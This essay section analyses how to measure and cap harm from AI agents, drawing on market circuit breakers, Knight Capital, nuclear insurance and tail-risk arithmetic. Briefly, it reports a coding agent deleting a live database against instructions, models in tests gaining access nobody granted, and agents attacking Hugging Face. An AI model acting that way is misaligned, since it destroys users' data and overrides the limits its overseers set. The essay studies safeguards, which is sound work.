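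Williams and Yampolskiy separately rate the energy of the surrounding system as low (household appliances and computers), medium (transport and small factories) or high (nuclear plants and spacecraft). They combine this rating with a "knowledge gap", which is large when people use a technology widely before they understand it well.

The energy rating works poorly when harm comes from taking away something people need. One of their case studies is HAL 9000, the fictional computer that runs a spacecraft in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and can cut off the crew's air using very little energy. They rate the energy of its life support as low and the technology as well understood, so the potential damage comes out low. Yet they put the maximum damage from the same system at $10 billion and four lives.

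### One agent measured three ways

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent that can make payments of up to $1 million in total. The agent can also open a database of 5,000 customers, where a breach would cost about $150 per record, and it has a deployment key, which lets it replace the software that runs the shop.

An adversary with the key could shut the shop for ten days, at a cost of $500,000 a day. The shop's software can also make payments from the same account and read the same database, so the adversary could take the money and the data.

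| Access | Number of permissions | Money and records directly in reach | Damage if an adversary held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment account | 2 (create, approve) | $1 million | $1 million |
| Customer database | 4 (search, read, edit, export) | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Deployment key | 1 (release software) | none | $6.75 million |

The database ranks first by number of permissions, the payment account by money and records, and the deployment key by what an adversary could do with it. The key ranks last by either of the first two measures.

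The key's $6.75 million already includes the payments and the database, so adding up the last column, which gives $8.5 million, would count them twice. The $6.75 million could also be too low. If the shop's own software enforces the payment limit, anyone with the key could remove the limit, and the loss could be as large as the account balance.

### How the candidates compare

No candidate measure does as well as tonnes on all four tests. The best substitute is probably a list of the money, records and physical hazards the system can reach, with separate lines for each type of harm and for anything irreversible. The company could then have a team use the best available AI tools to look for anything missing from the list. It would have to repeat the exercise whenever the model or its access changed, whereas a chemical company does not need to recount until its next delivery.

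| Measure | Countable before an accident | Adds up | Hard to change unnoticed | Rises with possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes of a chemical | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for one substance |
| Training compute | Yes | No | Yes, unless training resumes | Weakly |
| Registered users | Yes | Yes, apart from overlaps | Partly, the provider can see it | Weakly |
| Copies running | Yes, by the operator | Yes | No | Only if they reach more |
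| Permissions and tools | Yes, if the list is complete | No, they combine | No | Weakly |
| Money and records within reach | Mostly | Within one type | No | Yes, within one type |
| Expected harm | Only with better data | Yes, as an average | No | Not reliably |
| Insured limits per model provider | Only if insurers know who uses AI | Yes | Mostly | Up to the policy limits |
| Damage by an adversary | As a rough estimate | No, entries overlap | No | Yes |
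| Energy of the surrounding system | In three broad classes | No | Mostly | Only for some harms |

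## Limits built into software: trading halts, exposure limits and spending caps

A company that can't reduce its software's access may still be able to limit what the software does with it. Stock exchanges and brokers have tried this for decades, using limits that exist only as rules and code.

### What each trading limit caps

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6 percent. A year later, US exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which temporarily stop all trading in shares when prices fall too far. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) explains the current version, which dates from 2012. It measures falls in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 percent or 13 percent stops trading for 15 minutes. Each of these two halts can happen only once a day, and not from 3:25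 pm onwards. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

None of these thresholds sets a maximum loss. Prices can keep falling after a halt, and the next day's thresholds are calculated from the lower closing price. Two consecutive daily falls of 20 percent would cost investors 36 percent. Even a single day's fall can exceed 20 percent, because bad news overnight can make shares open more than 20 percent below the previous close.

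Individual shares have separate limits, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell about 9 percent that afternoon, short of the 10 percent trigger then in force, and recovered within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for one cent. Each share now has a price band, which for a large company normally extends 5 percent above and below its average price over the previous five minutes. Nobody can trade outside the band, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Because the band follows the price, it limits the speed of a fall but not its size. A share that lost 5 percent every five minutes would be down 46 percent after an hour.

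Rule 15c3-5 limits the orders of a single firm. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies it to brokers that trade directly on an exchange. Before orders reach the market, the brokers' systems must reject obvious mistakes, such as duplicates, and any order that would take the firm or a customer past a credit or capital threshold the broker has set in advance. The threshold limits how much a firm can buy or sell, not how much it can lose. Someone who buys $10 million of shares can lose at most $10 million, but someone who sells the same amount short, by selling borrowed shares that they must buy back later, can lose more because there is no limit to how far the price can rise.

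### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in American shares. In July 2012 it updated the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the program still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

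Power Peg originally had its own limit, a counter that stopped it from sending orders once it had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. From 27 July 2012 Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

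On the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the other seven servers, but this started Power Peg on those as well.

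Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

None of Knight's limits stopped the orders. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to any automatic stop. The final positions were more than 3,300 times that limit. They grew by an average of $2 million every 0.8 seconds, so an automatic stop would have triggered almost immediately. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its positions, and the same percentage loss on a $2 million position would have been about $140,000. The account also held trades from other sources, so a stop might have blocked legitimate business.

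The main monitoring screen showed positions only after trades were made. It did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. A cap on order prices did not apply to the 212 orders because customers had sent them before the market opened. No check compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it.

Rule 15c3-5 already required two of the missing limits. The SEC found that Knight had no firm-wide capital threshold that could block orders, and no adequate check for mistaken orders just before they went to the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying these findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, so it knew how to build them. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading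 desk used test data by mistake, and had responded by fixing only the system involved.

### The halts of March 2020

Before 2020, a market-wide trading halt had occurred in the United States on only one day, in October 1997. In March 2020, as covid spread, there were four in ten days. The falls in the table are measured from the previous day's close.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
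|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am, one second after opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On all four days the market fell further after trading resumed, so the case for the halts is that they calmed trading. The evidence for that is mixed. The MWCB Working Group found that prices became steadier after the halts and concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended. But the group was made up of the exchanges and the brokers' regulator FINRA, with advisers from trading firms, and it was judging the exchanges' own rules. Prices might also have settled without a halt.

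*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile and trading more expensive immediately after the market reopened. But investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest, and the study concludes that the halts helped overall. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working before the halts, and suggests in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that it would probably have been fine without them.

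### Whether a halt attracts the fall it is meant to stop

Some economists argue that the prospect of a trading halt can make one more likely, which they call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how this could happen. Investors can't sell their shares during a halt, so those who fear being stuck sell early. The price has to drop to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer.

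They tested the model on trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Prices became more volatile as the market approached a threshold, and volatility rose faster the closer the market got. That fits the model, but the market gets closer to the first threshold, a 7 percent fall, only by falling further that day. A bigger fall usually means worse news, which could make prices volatile even without a circuit breaker.

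*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, reports the opposite for March 2020, when traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The federation represents exchanges, so it has an interest in the result. But *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, also reports less trading and more stability before most of the nine halts it covers in six countries. The Working Group adds that prices in March 2020 fell past 7 percent and settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. This is weak evidence against a magnet effect, which concerns what happens before prices reach a threshold. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time to observe prices approaching the threshold.

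The strongest case for the magnet effect comes from China, which introduced circuit breakers in January 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended trading for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index had fallen 5 percent by 1:12 pm, and the day's trading ended at 1:33 pm. On 7 January the first halt came at 9:42 am, and the market closed for the day at 9:58 am, about a minute after reopening. Regulators suspended the mechanism that evening. A spokesman said the mechanism was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

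Jian, Zhu and colleagues studied those four days second by second in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. As the index neared a threshold, the general trend and volatility of prices did not change, but sudden jumps became more likely. They found no such pattern in a period just before the circuit breakers existed, although the index also fell sharply then. This comparison makes the study better evidence than the American futures data, but it comes from only two bad days.

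China's thresholds were probably too tight. The CSI 300 had lost 45 percent in three months in 2015, so falls of 5 percent were not exceptional, and once trading resumed, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would end it for the day. The United States had made a similar mistake. In October 1997 a fall of only 4.5 percent caused the first halt, and trading ended for the day less than half an hour after it resumed. Regulators later concluded that the thresholds were too low and that their closeness might have encouraged selling.

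A smaller chemical tank has no equivalent problem, because chlorine does not escape faster when a valve is about to close.

### Caps on AI agents

Companies that deploy AI agents use limits similar to those in financial markets. A spending limit is the simplest. In September 2025 the payments company Stripe and OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT that use a payment token valid for only one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time. Stripe enforces the limit, so it does not depend on the AI system's judgment. But a limit on each purchase does not limit the total, so a thousand $100 tokens could still cost a customer $100,000.

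A budget for computing power is a much weaker limit on harm. At Kimi K2.6's price of $4 per million tokens, $10 pays for 2.5 million tokens of text, and an agent could write a command to delete a database in a few dozen tokens.

A rate limit caps how many requests or actions an agent can make in a given time. In August 2025 Anthropic added weekly limits to subscriptions for its Claude models, partly because some customers were running its coding agent around the clock. The purpose was to share out scarce computing power, but a rate limit can also slow down an accident. The most harm that can happen under one is:

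maximum harm = agents × actions per minute × minutes until someone stops them × harm per action

Suppose a rate limit lets an agent export at most 10 customer records a minute. If someone checks its work every day, it can copy at most 14,400 records before they notice. If nobody notices for twelve weeks, which is how long OpenAI took to tell Australia's government about the Medicare breach, it can copy 1.2 million. Stopping the agent at that point doesn't make the copied records secret again. A rate limit also helps little if a single action does most of the damage.

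Separate accounts limit how much harm a single action can do. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it not to change anything. The customer recovered the data, and Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

In a staged release, a company gives a new system to a few users before everyone else. Anthropic started with 1,000 subscribers when it released an agent that operates the Chrome browser in August 2025. In 2026 it is also staging the release of its standard for agents that control physical devices. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1 percent of the affected computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

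But staging helps only if the fault shows up during the early stages. Knight installed its new code over several days, and the server it missed caused no trouble until the exchange's new programme began on 1 August.

### Compared with a smaller tank

A smaller tank limits a leak without anyone having to act, but a software cap has to work when it is needed. In March 2020, the Chicago exchange that lists S&P 500 futures halted trading in them by hand, about a minute after each market-wide halt began. Traders traded about 4,400 contracts during those delays.

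A cap can also fail for the same reason as the program it limits. Knight's counter was part of the program it was supposed to stop, and a change to that program disabled it. The Therac-25 had a similar weakness, because its maker had replaced independent interlocks with software.

Adding a second cap helps less if the two can fail together. Suppose each of two caps fails one time in 100 when needed. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each cap's failures come from a shared fault, both fail about one time in 900. An outside company such as a bank or a payment processor is less likely to share a fault with the agent, which is a good reason to let it enforce the limit.

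Software caps are easy to change, which has advantages as well as risks. An administrator can raise or lower a spending limit quickly, whereas it took a quarter of a century after Bhopal to eliminate methyl isocyanate from the plant in Institute, West Virginia.

The closest software equivalent of a smaller tank is a fixed amount of money or access that the owner grants in advance. In 2012, American share trades settled three business days after they were made, so Knight could buy billions of dollars of shares without having the money. If Knight had needed to pay from a prepaid account, its purchases would have stopped when the account was empty. Similarly, an agent with a prepaid balance of $500 and no other way to pay can spend only $500, even if it misjudges every purchase.

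This limit still depends on the bank to refuse further payments, and it covers only money. An agent that finds a password to another account has more to spend, just as the models in Anthropic's tests gained access that nobody had granted them. The owner can also accidentally remove the limit by setting the account to refill automatically.

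## Using industrial accident records to forecast AI accidents

An AI agent with a prepaid balance of $500 can spend no more than that. Few AI deployments have such a clear limit, so people trying to judge how much harm AI could do often turn to accident records from other industries. Some use these records to explain what causes accidents, and others to estimate how large accidents are likely to be. The explanations can apply to AI even if it has no hazard inventory, but the size estimates apply only if something similar limits the harm.

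### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. He argued that some systems will eventually have a major accident however careful their operators are, because they are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part quickly disrupts the others. A nuclear plant has both features. A railway is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in a predictable sequence. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over a sick professor's class.

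Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, apply this scheme to AI. Early translation programs worked in separate steps whose results engineers could check, but a single neural network now does the whole job and produces no intermediate results. Coupling was still loose when they wrote, because few products fed one model's output into another, but they expected it to tighten. They add to the scheme that AI models are easy to obtain, unlike reactors, and that the models are incomplete, meaning they work only up to a certain level of accuracy. For a car that takes instructions through a language model, they suggest a confirmation screen, which loosens the coupling by making a person approve each action.

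None of this advice depends on a ceiling on severity, and the prediction about coupling has held up well. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were exchanging thousands of messages and files. But the claim that an accident is only a matter of time is of little use to a forecaster, because the wait could be long. An accident with a 1 percent chance of happening each year takes about 69 years to become more likely than not. The claim also leaves open how severe the accident would be. Bianchi and colleagues expected no fatal risks from AI any time soon, although one of their examples is an applicant in India who starved after an automated system denied them food rations.

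Perrow dealt with size more directly in a later book, *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), which proposes reducing concentrations of energy, people and economic power. Smaller stocks of energy, including explosive and toxic materials, lower the inventory ceiling, and moving people away from them lowers the population ceiling. Spreading out economic power reduces the number of customers who depend on one company. This last proposal applies most directly to AI because three providers supply the models for most deployments. Breaking up that market would reduce the number of deployments affected by one provider's failure, but not the number affected by a flaw that the competing models share.

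### Nuclear liability and insurance

Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works for an AI insurer, uses the nuclear industry as a model for how to pay for AI accidents. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models carry strict, exclusive and limited liability for catastrophes. This means a developer would have to pay even if it had not been careless, nobody else would be liable, and the law would cap the amount. Developers would also have to buy insurance.

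The cap in this scheme is legal rather than physical. Like an insurer's policy limit, it determines who pays but does not reduce the damage. Trout suggests that raising it far above about $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful. In the companion paper *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) turns to the government as insurer of last resort for risks that private companies can't cover.

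Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects insurers to study how accidents could happen, because there are too few past losses to average. The nuclear record gives some support for this. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while the US government's 1975 estimate was once in 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual events showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

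That success concerns how often accidents happen, not how large they can be. Nuclear insurers pay only up to a policy limit, so they don't have to estimate losses beyond it. Trout proposes limits of about $2 billion or more for AI developers. The fair premium for a $2 billion policy depends only on the chances of losses up to $2 billion, so it is the same whether the worst possible accident would cost $3 billion or $3 trillion.

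Insurers have also misjudged severity. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion. During the covid pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had modelled pandemics, while insurers that covered interrupted business took heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers can price risks they have thought of but fail badly with those they have not. A forecaster who relies on a reference class has the same weakness, because the class contains only the kinds of event that have already happened.

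*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) responds to the objection that nuclear weapons are a poor comparison for AI because they have clear physical constraints. It says that it compares AI with civilian nuclear power instead. This comparison avoids any parallel with an arms race, but a power station is also physically constrained by the radioactivity of its core, so the response doesn't address the difference in severity.

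Whether a nuclear accident counts as complex depends on the purpose of the comparison. Perrow, who was describing how accidents start, put nuclear plants among the most complex systems. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, is concerned with compensating people afterwards, and puts nuclear accidents in a low-complexity class, in which it is fairly easy to identify the victims and measure their losses. An AI system could resemble a reactor in how its accidents start but not in how easy it is to compensate the victims. Tran argues that AI harms do not fit any one class, and that private insurance works best when harms are "bounded in scope and duration".

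### An average with an uncertain ceiling

Suppose accidents that kill at least 10 people follow a truncated power law with a tail exponent of 0.7. If no accident can kill more than 10,000 people, the average is about 163 deaths per accident. If the limit is 100 million deaths, the average is about 2,900.

A forecaster who is 95 percent sure of the lower ceiling should still use the average over both possibilities instead of 163. That average is 0.95 × 163 + 0.05 × 2,914, or about 300. Nearly half of it comes from the higher ceiling, which the forecaster thinks is probably wrong.

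Nobody has measured either the exponent or the ceilings for AI, and the result depends heavily on the exponent, as the table shows.

| Chance that the ceiling is 100 million | Average deaths, exponent 0.7 | Average deaths, exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 163 | 29 |
| 1% | 191 | 29 |
| 5% | 301 | 29 |
| 20% | 713 | 29 |
| 100% | 2,914 | 30 |

With an exponent of 1.5, very large accidents are so rare that the ceiling hardly affects the average. Applying an industrial ceiling to AI accidents is therefore a serious mistake only if they also have a heavy tail.

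A clean record reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose 99 such accidents have happened and none killed more than 10,000 people. With an exponent of 0.7, this record is about 2.2 times as likely under the lower ceiling as under the higher one, so the probability of the higher ceiling falls from 5 percent to about 2.3 percent. The average is still about 228 deaths per accident, 40 percent more than under the lower ceiling alone.

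The record of AI incidents is shorter than the industrial one, and the systems it covers change faster. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period. They consider the data too noisy to support strong conclusions. Even if incidents did become less frequent, that does not show how large one could be. They also estimate that developing an AI agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with about 50 years for a nuclear plant. Many of the recorded incidents therefore come from systems that companies have already replaced.

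### A high ceiling does not make large accidents likely

The opposite mistake is to treat a catastrophe as likely because nothing rules it out. In the example, half of all accidents kill 27 people or fewer under either ceiling. Even if the ceiling is 100 million deaths, fewer than 1 percent of accidents kill more than 10,000 people. If there is only a 5 percent chance that the ceiling is that high, the chance that an accident kills more than 10,000 people is about 1 in 2,500.

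Hazards that can spread often don't. American laboratories reported 639 possible releases, and none spread further. A forecaster who relied only on the 1977 influenza epidemic would therefore badly overestimate the danger of a typical laboratory escape, but the 639 reports alone include no large epidemic to learn from.

Not knowing the ceiling also doesn't justify assuming the highest possible one. Using the world's population of about 8 billion as the ceiling would give an average of about 10,900 deaths per accident, 67 times the figure for a ceiling of 10,000. The world's population is a valid ceiling for any accident, however harmless the system, so the evidence has to come from what the system can reach. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions will restrict AI systems' access, which is a reason to give the high ceiling a small probability but not to leave it out.

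### Perrier's threshold model

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, offers a theoretical reason to expect a heavy tail. In the model, an AI system does no harm while some quantity stays below a threshold, and its behaviour changes suddenly once the quantity crosses it. The quantity could be computing power or the strength of an attack, and Perrier leaves the choice open. If u is the distance past the threshold, and k and q are positive constants, the model allows two relationships:

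- loss = k / u^q, so that the loss is greatest just past the threshold
- loss = k × u^q, so that the loss starts at zero and grows

Under the first formula, the loss grows without limit as u approaches zero. If u is equally likely to take any small value, the chance of a loss above x falls as a power law, x to the power −1/q. With q equal to 1, a loss ten times as large requires u to be a tenth as large, so it is ten times rarer. The heavy tail follows from assuming that the loss is unlimited at the threshold.

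Under the second formula, a large loss requires the quantity u to far exceed the threshold. The loss has a heavy tail only if u has one. If something limits u, such as a finite stock of chips, it also limits the loss.

The paper's main theorem requires the largest losses to occur ever closer to the threshold, as in the first formula. But its working example, a type of sudden change called a fold, follows the second formula, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition. Perrier describes the work as a toy model and doesn't test it on data. It isn't yet evidence about the tail exponent for AI accidents, but it could help if researchers found a real threshold of this kind, because they could then try to keep systems well below it.

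### What 272 experts expect

A forecaster without a suitable record or a tested model can ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy.

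On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as before. The highest average was 21.5 percent, for dangerous capabilities such as deception and skill at cyberattacks. Even assuming that governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, the experts put every risk at 5 percent or more.

These figures are evidence that many specialists are worried, but Saeri and colleagues describe them as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The experts also disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, which is the part of the distribution that matters most for a limit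 on severity.

The survey could not provide a ceiling or a tail exponent even if every answer were accurate. The top level has no upper limit, so 2 million deaths and 2 billion count the same. It also combines different kinds of harm. Trout and colleagues put American losses from the September 2001 attacks at roughly $150 billion in today's money, enough to count as catastrophic on this scale, although about 3,000 people died. Many of the 24 risks, including deliberate attacks, unemployment and environmental damage, are not accidents.

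A forecaster also cannot combine the 18 probabilities into one. Saeri and colleagues warn against doing so because they did not ask about the combined chance and the risks are probably correlated. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 percent.

### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster should choose the reference class for severity based on what would stop the harm from growing in a particular deployment, so two systems that run the same model can belong to different classes.

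| What limits the harm | Example | Cases to compare | How to find the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stock at one site | An agent that runs an isolated chlorine plant | Accidents at similar plants | Measure the stock and count the people in range |
| The number of machines with the same fault | One model used in hundreds of hospitals | Faulty software updates | Count the machines and estimate the harm through each |
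| The extent of a network | An agent that switches power lines | Blackouts | Map the connected grid |
| The number of computers it can infect | A model that copies itself | Computer worms | Estimate how many vulnerable computers could run it |
| Money that somebody else controls | A shopping agent with a prepaid balance | Payment errors and fraud | Check the balance and whether it refills |

The cases that help estimate how often accidents happen may differ from those that help estimate how severe they could be. Perrow's work on nuclear plants can help an engineer find dangerous interactions in hospital software, but studying a reactor core does not help estimate how many hospitals could fail together.

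If several limits could apply, the forecaster should estimate the chance of each and average over them, as in the example with two ceilings. The forecaster should also recheck the choice whenever the system's access changes. If the owner of the isolated chlorine plant connects its agent to the internet, accidents at similar plants are no longer a sufficient guide.
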